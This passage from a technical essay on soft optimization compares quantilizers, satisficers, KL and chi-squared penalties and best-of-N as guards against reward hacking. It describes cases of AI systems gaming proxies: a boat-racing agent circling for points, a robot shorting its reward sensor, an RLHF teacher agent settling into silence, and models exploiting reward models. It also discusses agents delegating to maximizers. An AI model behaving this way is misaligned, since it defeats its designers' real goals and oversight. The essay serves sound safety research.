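This condition limits the probability of each action to b(a)/q. Within these limits, the quantilizer has the highest average score. It gives the top-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens when the base probabilities used so far add up to q. Any other policy would put some probability on a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one was still below its limit, and moving that probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the average. In the five plans with q = 0.5, the quantilizer gives E, D, C and B probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.60, which leaves nothing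 for A.

The first half of this proof does not use the score. An agent that ordered the plans alphabetically, or from worst to best, would have the same cost limit. The second half uses the order of the scores but not their sizes. Rescoring the plans from 1 to 5, as in the first section, would not change the quantilizer's choices.

So the ordering need not come from expected utility. Designers could rank plans by their worst-case results, by a judge's pairwise comparisons, or by their median outcomes. Ranking by the median is a case of "quantile maximization", which Rostek (2010) studied in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*. Despite the similar name, this is a different rule from quantilization. But to choose a sensible q, designers must weigh a higher score against a higher limit on hidden cost, so they need numbers for both in the same units.

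### When imitating or maximizing does better

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined what designers must assume for quantilizing to be the best strategy. In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, the agent knows an explicit reward, the proxy score, but its true performance is that reward plus an implicit reward it can't see. A hidden cost is a negative implicit reward, but the implicit reward is positive when an action does some good that the score leaves out.

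The agent also has demonstrations from people. The designers trust that these have an average implicit reward of at least −k, because a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still demonstrate it. Carey looked for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance, assuming that the implicit reward is as unfavourable as the demonstrations allow. Which strategy is best depends on how good or bad the unseen effects can be.

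| Implicit reward of any action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, but may be arbitrarily bad | Quantilize | average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, but may be arbitrarily good | Maximize or imitate | highest score − c, or human average − k |
| May be arbitrarily good or bad | Imitate | human average − k |

Taylor's original setting is the first row with c = 0, where unseen effects can only be harmful. Suppose the designers of the five-plan agent know that human plans have an average hidden harm of 1.23, but not which plans cause it. A quantilizer then guarantees at least its average score minus 1.23/q. This guarantee is highest at q = 0.5, where it is 3.48, and drops to −4.6 at q = 0.1. The designers could choose the best q without knowing that E was the dangerous plan. If they feared an average hidden harm of 3, the guarantee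 at q = 0.5 would fall to −0.06, and they should imitate people instead, which guarantees 0.97.

Unseen benefits weaken the guarantee because they can mask harm in the demonstrations. If each plan could have an implicit reward of up to 1, the guarantee at q = 0.5 would drop from 3.48 to 2.48, below the 2.74 for imitation.

In the second row, a limit on harm favors maximizing. If no plan could have a hidden cost above 5, a maximizer would be sure of at least 10 − 5 = 5. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 is guaranteed only 0.94. It never picks plan A, so in the worst case each of the other plans has a hidden cost of 5, balanced by a large unseen benefit in A.

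If there is no limit to how good or harmful an action can be, any departure from the demonstrations can be disastrous. An agent that departs from them must take some action more often than people do and another less often. If the first action is terrible and the second is wonderful, people may do well on average while the agent does arbitrarily badly.

Carey's analysis also counts against some common ways of combining imitation with reward, such as maximizing a weighted sum of an action's score and its resemblance to human behaviour. This usually selects a single best action. When the range of actions is continuous, each action has a base probability of zero, so the density ratio, and therefore the possible loss, is infinite.

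The first row may be realistic for an AI with a narrow job, but its designers have to believe that the score or the demonstrations cover everything important, and that the AI won't lose large benefits that people unknowingly produce. An AI acting freely in the world is closer to the last row.

### Choosing a base distribution

Demski and Garrabrant find quantilizing appealing partly because designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. Designers still have to find such a class. Random motor commands or random text would be mostly useless, and a tiny fraction of them might include some very dangerous actions. Human behaviour is a more natural choice, but someone has to model it accurately, including the probabilities of rare actions.

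MIRI gives the example of an AI designed to reduce the number of people with cancer. It could do this by making another fatal illness more common. A base distribution modelled on human researchers gives this plan almost no probability, so a quantilizer will almost never choose it, even if it scores highest.

Improving the base distribution can matter more than adjusting q. Suppose the designers remove plan E from the table and scale up the other base probabilities. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then picks D about 40% of the time and C otherwise. Its net value rises from −3.6 to 6, while its score barely falls. However, designers who could recognize every plan like E would have less need for a quantilizer. The base also affects how selective a given q is, because adding useless plans to the base brings more of the useful ones into the top tenth.

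A quantilizer's guarantee gives less protection against harm that is already common under the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the problem with a small exact model that compares flexible optimization with a choice among a limited family of policies. The base policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, flexible optimization reaches a true reward of about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as it continues, while the limited family ends at 0.60. When the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, even the limited family can reach a proxy reward of 0.87 with a true reward of only 0.04. These policies are not quantilizers, but a quantilizer can fail in the same way. If people often do something harmful that the score rewards, expected harm is already high under the base distribution, and the guarantee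 allows up to 1/q times that amount.

Taylor also identified a difficulty with base actions that have very large effects. An ordinary decision might do enormous good or harm through a long chain of consequences, and the two may cancel out on average. Suppose people choose equally often between a plan with an unseen benefit of 1,000 and one with an unseen harm of 1,000. If the harmful plan has a slightly higher score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will always choose it. The limit on expected harm still holds, because it applies only to harm and not to the net effect. People cause an average harm of 500 and the quantilizer causes 1,000, which is the most the limit allows when q = 0.5. But the average net effect falls from zero to −1,000.

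### Handing the job to a maximizer

A satisficer may rewrite itself as a maximizer or build one, as the last section described. MIRI argues that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer's rule specifies a distribution over actions, not just a threshold to reach. Suppose a person doing the job would build a powerful maximizer and put it in charge one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000, no matter how well that action scores.

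This makes delegation unlikely, though not impossible, only if delegation is rare in the base distribution. If the base describes engineers who routinely hand hard problems to optimization software, the limit gives little protection. Similarly, a base modelled on people, unlike the uniform one that Turner and Tadepalli considered, could make seizures of power rare, but that protection would come from the human data rather than the choice rule.

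The 1/q limit can also be read as a limit on information. Some critics argue that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose output is only about log₂(1/q) bits long.

### Repeated choices

The guarantee covers one draw from one distribution. Agents usually make many decisions, and then the order of operations matters. Taylor considers two independent games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8.

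If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it picks a number between 0.875 and 1 both times. These pairs fill a square with 1/64 of the area of all possible pairs, so the agent is 64 times as likely as the base distribution to land there. If all the hidden cost lies in that square, the agent's expected cost is also 64 times as high. The agent could instead treat both games as a single choice and quantilize over pairs. The top eighth of pairs are those that add up to at least 1.5, which form a triangle. No pair is then more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected cost is at most 8 times as high.

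The lower limit reduces the average total score to about 1.67 for quantilizing jointly, compared with 1.875 for quantilizing separately. But a joint quantilizer with q = 1/64, which has the same cost factor of 64 as the separate one, averages about 1.88, slightly better for the same risk, as the proof requires. The gap in risk grows rapidly with more games. For ten games at q = 1/8, quantilizing separately could multiply the cost by 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

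Quantilizing jointly is safer, but the agent has to treat its whole future as a single choice, with a base distribution over entire plans. An agent could safely quantilize one step at a time if the hidden cost were additive, meaning that the total is the sum of the costs of the individual actions. The cost of each choice would then be at most 1/q times its usual amount, and so would the total.

Taylor warns that the additive assumption can fail badly. In one example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution makes each equally likely. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. If the AI's trades spelled out the code of a dangerous AI, the computer would run it. No single trade is more than twice as likely as in the base distribution, so under the additive assumption the AI is at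 most twice as harmful as random trading. But all of the harm comes from the exact sequence of trades, which random trading would almost never produce. A quantilizer acting independently each minute wouldn't produce it either. The additive assumption therefore permits agents that nobody should trust, which is a problem if the safety argument rests on it.

### Quantilizing in a changing environment

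Kosoy extended the idea to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent whose next state depends on its present state and its action. Each state has a reward and, in Kosoy's version, may also have an unknown penalty. The designers supply a base policy and assume that its average penalty is at most 1. A weight η converts penalties into units of reward.

The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. This depends on how much of its time the policy spends in each state, counting earlier time more heavily than later time. The worst penalty function puts everything on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. The value to maximize is therefore

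average reward − η × (highest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the base policy's time there).

For example, suppose the base policy spends 2% of its time in a storeroom with a reward of 2, and the rest in a workshop with a reward of 1. An agent that always stays in the storeroom has a ratio of 50 there. With η = 0.01, its guaranteed value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is better than the base policy's 1.02 − 0.01 = 1.01. With η = 0.05, its guaranteed value falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the agent does best by following the base policy, which guarantees 0.97. A small enough η therefore lets the agent maximize reward completely, much as a small q does.

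Kosoy calls a policy that solves this problem "quantilal". As in ordinary optimization, an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate can choose its actions based on its present state alone. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, however, a quantilal policy may have to randomize. Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) shows how to find one with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the shares of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. The constraints make these shares add up to 1, fit the way the environment moves between states, and exclude any state that the base policy never visits. One more constraint for each state covers the case where the whole penalty is in that state. The computing time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, so by this measure quantilizing is not fundamentally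 harder than ordinary optimization.

But the penalties still add up over time. The guarantee would not cover the share-trading example unless the state included the whole record of trades. The number of possible records doubles every minute, so even a program that is efficient in the number of states would soon become useless.

### A quantilizing agent for corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues at the Australian National University and DeepMind applied quantilization to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In their example, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

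Their agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. This is closer to a satisficer with a random tie-break than to Taylor's rule, because it fixes a threshold rather than a fraction. If only one state passes the threshold, the agent always chooses it. The guarantee therefore needs assumptions about how many good and bad states there are.

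Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a small share of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. On a scale from 0 to 1, at least 10% of states must have a true reward of 0.9 or more, at least 5% must have 0.95 or more, and so on. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968, and at least 3.2% of states pass it. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes too, and corrupt states make up about 3.2% of those that pass. The agent then has a 96.8% chance of a true reward of at least 0.968, so its average true reward is at least about 0.94 and its regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning agents can have a regret close to 1.

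Randomizing helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer would choose. It would not help if corruption were spread randomly across states.

The method is harder to apply when the agent can't stay in one state. Drawing among high-scoring policies may fail, because thousands of them could visit the same state with a corrupt reward. Everitt and colleagues' general version draws among policies that get their rewards from different states, but they consider it impractical to run, and its guarantee is often weak.

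They tested the simple idea on a five-by-five grid. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the true reward after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard learning method that mostly takes the action it estimates to be best.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
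|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely from run to run, depending on which tile the agent settled on. Choosing uniformly at random among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles would give 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72, and the agent with a threshold of 0.2 came close to these values. In principle all three thresholds allow the same tiles, so the poor results for the higher thresholds with one goal tile presumably come from how the agents learned.

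Everitt and colleagues also discuss a real failure. An agent playing a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. They think a quantilizing agent could probably give up that 20% and choose from a large range of winning policies.

### Carey's experiments with human demonstrations

Carey's 2019 tests used three games, each with a proxy score that rewards the wrong behaviour. In *Mountain Car*, a car has to get out of a valley, but the score rewards being further to the right, so a maximizer stays on the right-hand hill without finishing. In *Hopper*, a simulated leg should hop forward, but the score rewards leaning, so a maximizer leans and falls over. In *Video Pinball*, the proxy is the game's own score, which a maximizer can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey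 assumes the designer doesn't want this.

The demonstrations were 901 recorded games of *Mountain Car*, 3,835 of *Hopper* and 380 of *Video Pinball*. Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction q, with q set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. For comparison, Carey trained an imitator on all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent on the proxy score.

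The quantilizers achieved better true performance than the reinforcement learning agents in all three games. In *Hopper*, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In *Mountain Car* and *Video Pinball*, quantilizing was somewhat worse than imitating.

These results do not match the theory very well. *Video Pinball* was the only game that met the guarantee's conditions, because its implicit reward could never be positive, yet quantilizing worked best in *Hopper*. Carey notes that the proof applies to an exact quantilizer, while these networks only approximated one from a sample of games. Lack of data may be part of the explanation, since with q = 0.01 the top fraction contains about 38 games of *Hopper* but only about four of *Video Pinball*. The experiments are mainly of historical interest, because they used five training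 runs for each setting and networks that are small by today's standards.

### Evidence from language models

A method called best-of-N is closely related to quantilizing. A language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. No answer is more than N times as likely to be returned as it would be if the model wrote only one, so best-of-10 has the same cost limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. By Taylor's proof, the quantilizer's average score is at least as high as that of best-of-10.

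Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured how often the top-scoring answers are worse than average. Their "tail excess" is the average true reward of answers above some score percentile, minus the average for all answers. This equals a quantilizer's gain over imitation. For example, the tail excess above the 99th percentile is the gain for q = 0.01.

One test used public data with 32 answers to each question, covering five kinds of task and 65 pairings of a task with a reward model. Failures at the top of the reward model's ranking were rare, and all of them were in code generation. In a more controlled test, a language model generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one reward model was given both the question and the answer, the top 1% of its ranking were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than the average answer. When it was given only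 the answers, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have done worse than picking an answer at random.

Accuracy across all answers may not reveal this kind of failure. In simulations where the reward model made its largest errors on the worst answers, best-of-N could do worse than picking an answer at random. In one failing case, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Designers would need to check the top fraction itself, using answers whose true quality they know.

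Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers will perform significantly worse because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, not only where the score is wrong. It does not expect the benefits to justify this loss. The results from Gui and colleagues lend this some support. If top-scoring answers are usually the best ones, a quantilizer gives up quality on most tasks to avoid failures on a few. But their tests marked each answer only as right or wrong, so no mistake counted as worse than another. Quantilizers are meant for cases like plan E, where a single choice can do far more harm than all the others do good.

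## Do soft-optimal policies limit optimization?

A quantilizer applies a sharp cutoff, keeping the relative odds of plans in the top fraction and giving the rest no probability. A soft-optimal policy shifts probability gradually, making better-scoring actions more likely without always taking the best one. Its standard version is far more common than the quantilizer because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score well with a reward model that predicts human judgements. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model. This penalty limits optimization, but it restrains rare, extreme actions only weakly because it limits the average departure from the reference model rather than the departure for each action.

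### Deriving the policy

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the density ratio for each action, then average these logarithms using the agent's own probabilities:

KL(p‖b) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/b(a)).

The result is zero if the agent copies the base distribution and positive otherwise. It measures how much evidence an observer watching the agent would expect to gain that the actions come from the agent and not from the base. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

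The designer looks for the probabilities p that maximize

Σ p(a) × s(a) − (1/β) × KL(p‖b),

where s(a) is the score of action a, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent optimizes. Now let

p*(a) = b(a) × exp(β × s(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of b(a) × exp(β × s(a)) over all actions. Writing each score as a logarithm and collecting terms turns the objective into

(1/β) × [ln Z − KL(p‖p*)].

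Only the second term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals p*. The soft-optimal policy therefore multiplies each base probability by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. As β approaches 0, the agent imitates the base, and as β grows, the agent approaches a maximizer.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that Bayes' rule updates a belief in the same way, with the base as the prior and the score as evidence. A quantilizer fits the same scheme, and Kolb's research proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* describes it as updating the base on the score reaching a threshold. Kolb treats the KL method as a baseline to improve on and suggests smoothly capping the score at the threshold, so that the agent gains little by exceeding it.

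### The five plans again

Setting β = 0.5 multiplies plan A's base probability by about 2.7 and plan E's by about 148. After rescaling, the agent picks A with probability 0.100, B with 0.268, C with 0.364, D with 0.160 and E with 0.109. Its average score is 6.45 and its average hidden cost is 11.6. Plan E is 10.9 times as likely as under the base distribution.

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no plan more than 10 times more likely, yet it has a higher average score (7.7) and a slightly lower hidden cost (11.3) than the soft-optimal policy. The soft-optimal policy looks much more cautious when measured by KL divergence (0.61 nats, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer). The quantilizer raises the probabilities of D and E by the same factor and drops A and B entirely, which is a large change on average. The soft-optimal policy changes the common plans less, and its largest increase is for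 the plan with the highest score.

Because β multiplies the scores, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. In this example, it would raise the probability of E from 11% to 40%. Rescoring the plans from 1 to 5, which leaves a quantilizer's choices unchanged, would make E only 4.5 times as likely as under the base distribution, instead of 10.9 times. The soft-optimal policy therefore needs cardinal scores, and designers must fix the unit of the score before a value of β has any meaning.

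### What a small average can hide

Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million, and the agent raises it to one in a thousand. The logarithm of the density ratio is 6.9, but the agent takes the action so rarely that the total divergence is only about 0.006 nats, about a hundredth of that in the example above. If all the hidden cost lies in that action, the expected cost still rises a thousandfold.

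A modest total can also allow a lasting change in behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an agent whose base distribution is a prediction of what trusted people would do. An ideal, open-minded predictor cannot be sure how people would act after something unprecedented. For any theory of their behaviour, there is another that fits all the data so far but predicts that they will start maximizing the agent's reward once a certain new event occurs. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the altered theory is only slightly more complicated than the original, so the predictor has to give it some credence.

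The agent can exploit this by waiting for such an event and then maximizing. This increases the divergence only once, by an amount that depends on how long the descriptions are and not on how safely the people behaved. More training data raises the safe limit on divergence, but extremely slowly. A quantilizer that used the same predictor as its base would have a related problem, because its guarantee would be relative to the predicted behavior and not to what the people actually do.

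The proof concerns an idealized predictor that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. It had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the original model for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 20 nats, it used much of the budget early to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and staying silent added almost no further divergence. An AI judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

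Lengthening the conversation lowered the average divergence per token but did not make empty replies less frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence. The averaging problem also arises within a single response. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that when the reward depends only on the final answer, a penalty on each token favours changing the few answer tokens rather than the reasoning that precedes them.

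Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible theory assigns to it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. An agent that stays close to this base would, with high probability, also stay close to the trusted people's behavior, but Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute the base.

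### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

No plan in the table scores more than 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers proxies that occasionally make enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The paper proves that if proxy scores under the base are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

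For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x². Scores above 1,000 then have a base probability of one in a million. Raising this to 1 in 100 adds at least about 10 to the average score, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. The agent could instead raise the probability of scores above a million from one in a trillion to 1 in 100,000. This also adds at least about 10, but with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. By aiming for ever rarer and larger scores, the agent can get the same gain with almost no divergence.

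If those scores are errors, the true value stays about the same as under the base. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The derivation of the soft-optimal policy also fails, because Z is infinite for every positive β and no policy is best. But with light-tailed scores, a small divergence allows only a small gain. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

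The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, and they note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. The problem isn't specific to KL divergence. An agent that picks at random among actions above a rising score threshold, like a quantilizer with a shrinking q, can also end up with no more true value than the base policy.

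Tests of two reward models found little sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring sequences also found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

The chi-squared divergence averages the density ratio itself, minus 1, instead of its logarithm:

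χ²(p‖b) = Σ p(a) × (p(a)/b(a) − 1).

Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1, but a KL divergence of only 0.006. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares how far each penalty lets the density ratio rise when scores run from 0 to R. The ceiling is about exp(βR) under KL, and adding a chi-squared penalty lowers it to roughly 1 + βR. If βR is 10, the ceilings are about 22,000 and 11.

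With a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy multiplies each plan's base probability by how far its score exceeds some threshold t, and gives no probability to plans that score below t. The next table compares three rules with nearly the same average score on the five plans.

| Rule | Average score | Density ratio of E | KL divergence | Average hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
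| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 6.45 | 10.9 | 0.61 | 11.6 | −5.1 |
| Chi-squared penalty, t = 3 | 6.46 | 4.8 | 0.78 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.32 | 6.47 | 3.1 | 0.80 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The rule with the lowest KL divergence has the highest hidden cost. In this example, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 beats imitation (3.48 vs. 2.74), but neither penalty does at any setting.

The three rules belong to one family, based on the Rényi divergences studied in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026). These divergences have an adjustable "order" that sets how heavily large density ratios count. Order 1 is KL, and order 2 is a rescaled chi-squared divergence. As the order goes to infinity, only the largest density ratio matters, and limiting that ratio leads to the quantilizer.

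Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, gave another argument for chi-squared. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and suppose it is positive. Measuring gains over the base in standard deviations, they proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty should be. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent has certainly improved on the base.

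The correlation r between score and net value is hard to know. For the five plans, r is −0.11 under the base distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Without plan E, r would be 0.98. Designers who estimated r from a few dozen human plans would probably never see E, so they would set the penalty far too low.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that two policies reach, not just the actions they take in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action but eventually leads to very different blood sugar levels. Penalizing differences in actions alone failed to improve on the base policy's true reward of −72,600, with either KL or chi-squared divergence. Penalizing differences in situations and actions together raised the true reward to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared.

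Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents against the worst true reward compatible with a given r. The resulting objective also contains a chi-squared penalty. In simulations of traffic, pandemics and diabetes, and in RLHF, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the earlier method. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, which was designed to maximize worst-case return. They also found that the earlier method had undertrained the network that estimates density ratios, so its agents still visited situations the base never reached. They know of no principled way to choose r.

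### Evidence from language models

In the RLHF test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

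The difference is clearer when rewards have heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on rewards raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which makes extreme scores much larger but keeps their order. Under a KL penalty, quality according to a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under penalties using divergences of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. Raising the rewards to a power would not have affected an exact quantilizer, which uses only their order. Every penalty had the same weight, and for the same policy a higher-order divergence is at least as large as a lower-order one, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall.

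They also trained a model to find token sequences that exploit a reward model, including ones that make no sense as text. The resulting rewards were heavy-tailed without any artificial transformation. Quality again rose and then fell with a KL penalty, but levelled off with penalties of order 2 and 4. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured in ordinary text may therefore give little reassurance about a model that searches for a reward model's weaknesses.

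Strengthening an ordinary KL penalty has had mixed results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from an AI judge that doesn't reason before answering. Reward hacking, where the model earned high scores from this judge for answers that a stronger judge rated poorly, was similar across KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty kept the model closer to the base model but reduced exploration. It describes the penalty as controlling how far the model moves but not in which direction.

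Staying near the base model can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong KL penalty reduced reward hacking. A stronger penalty cancelled this benefit and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty pulled the model back towards the base model's mix of honest and hacked answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

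Some researchers consider the KL penalty too strict. *CARE-RFT* (2026) argues that the penalty on a token grows without limit as its base probability approaches zero, which can block new and useful ways of reasoning. In its tests, training without the penalty improved mathematical performance more, but the penalty helped preserve factual accuracy and calibration.

The two complaints are compatible. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to almost certain adds about 14 nats of KL divergence, while raising it to one in a thousand adds almost none. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages a useful new way of reasoning, which has to become common before it improves average performance, but barely discourages a catastrophic action, which only has to become a little less rare to do harm. Some developers now leave out the KL penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward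 Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples.

### Setting the softness from the proxy's reliability

Designers still have to choose β, t or q. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes deriving the degree of optimization from how reliable the proxy has proved to be. In a simple version, which Taylor had already worked out, the designers know that the score differs from the true value by at most ε on average under the base distribution. They pick the q with the highest guarantee, as in the last section, but the guarantee is now the average score minus ε/q.

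For the five plans, imitating is best when ε is above 1.97. The best q is 0.5 when ε is between 0.47 and 1.97, 0.2 when it is between 0.07 and 0.47, and 0.05 when it is between 0.02 and 0.07. Always taking the top-scoring plan is best only when ε is below 0.02.

Gillen's own version gives the agent a probability distribution over possible utility functions and a limit on how badly this distribution predicts the true function for ordinary behaviour. Designers could get the limit by testing the agent's predictions on examples kept out of its training. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the agent also rules out the highest-scoring policies because their estimated values are too uncertain. Such a rule could exclude plan E, which an ordinary quantilizer never does.

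The method depends on how tight the limit is. Gillen cites a system for recognizing handwritten digits that had a theoretical upper limit on error of about 16% and an actual error of about 1.8%. A limit that loose would make an agent much more cautious than necessary. Test data also provides little information about situations it doesn't include, and Gillen acknowledges that strong optimization would require very high certainty about human values.

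A commenter objected that almost any penalty, including the KL penalty, is the best response to some worst-case problem. On this view, proving that a method is optimal matters less than showing that its worst cases resemble the errors designers face. Gillen replied that designers can measure average error, so they don't have to guess a number.

Another commenter doubted that the method would escape the problem quantilizers have with plans made one step at a time. Gillen hoped to avoid this by making each choice depend on the earlier ones, but had not shown that an approximate version keeps the guarantee. A practical worry is that developers will always be tempted to allow slightly more optimization than the limit permits. Each increase might do little damage, and they might notice only afterwards that they had gone too far. Gillen thinks a limit derived from evidence would be harder to relax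 than one chosen by hand.

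## Does a limit on search limit what the agent does?

A designer can leave the score unchanged and restrict how the agent searches for plans. The agent might stop at the first acceptable plan, compare only N candidates, or face a penalty for the time it spends searching. Its developers might also stop training it early. Limits like these can keep the agent's behavior close to that of the process that supplies its plans. They don't make those plans safe, and some of them restrict the agent less as search takes less time or compute.

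### Stopping at the first acceptable plan

Suppose an agent draws plans at random from the base distribution and takes the first one that scores at least 5. Plans B to E pass, and together they have half the base probability, so the agent needs two draws on average. It chooses each plan with the same probability as the quantilizer with q = 0.5, which has an average score of 5.94 and a net value of 3.48. Allowing more draws changes almost nothing, because the agent stops as soon as a plan passes.

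Coding systems often work like this, submitting the first program that passes a set of tests. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and one in ten wrong ones. The share of passing programs that are correct is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%,

and further attempts cannot raise it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that false passes limit accuracy in this way and that the best number of attempts is often small.

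People also tend to stop at an acceptable option. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked students at New York University to choose among sums of money written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus three". Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option involved 3 or 7 additions and subtractions. In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and, on average, chose an option that paid $3.12 less than the best one. With 40 options of 7 operations each, they missed it 65% of the time, and the average gap was $7.12.

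Another version, with 76 students and 1,066 lists, recorded how the students' choices changed over time. Students could change their selection at any time during two minutes. The selection they held at a random moment was the one that counted, so they had a reason to keep the best option they had found selected. Most looked through the options one by one and stopped when they found one that reached a certain value. The table shows the estimated stopping values.

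| Number of options | 3 operations each | 7 operations each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
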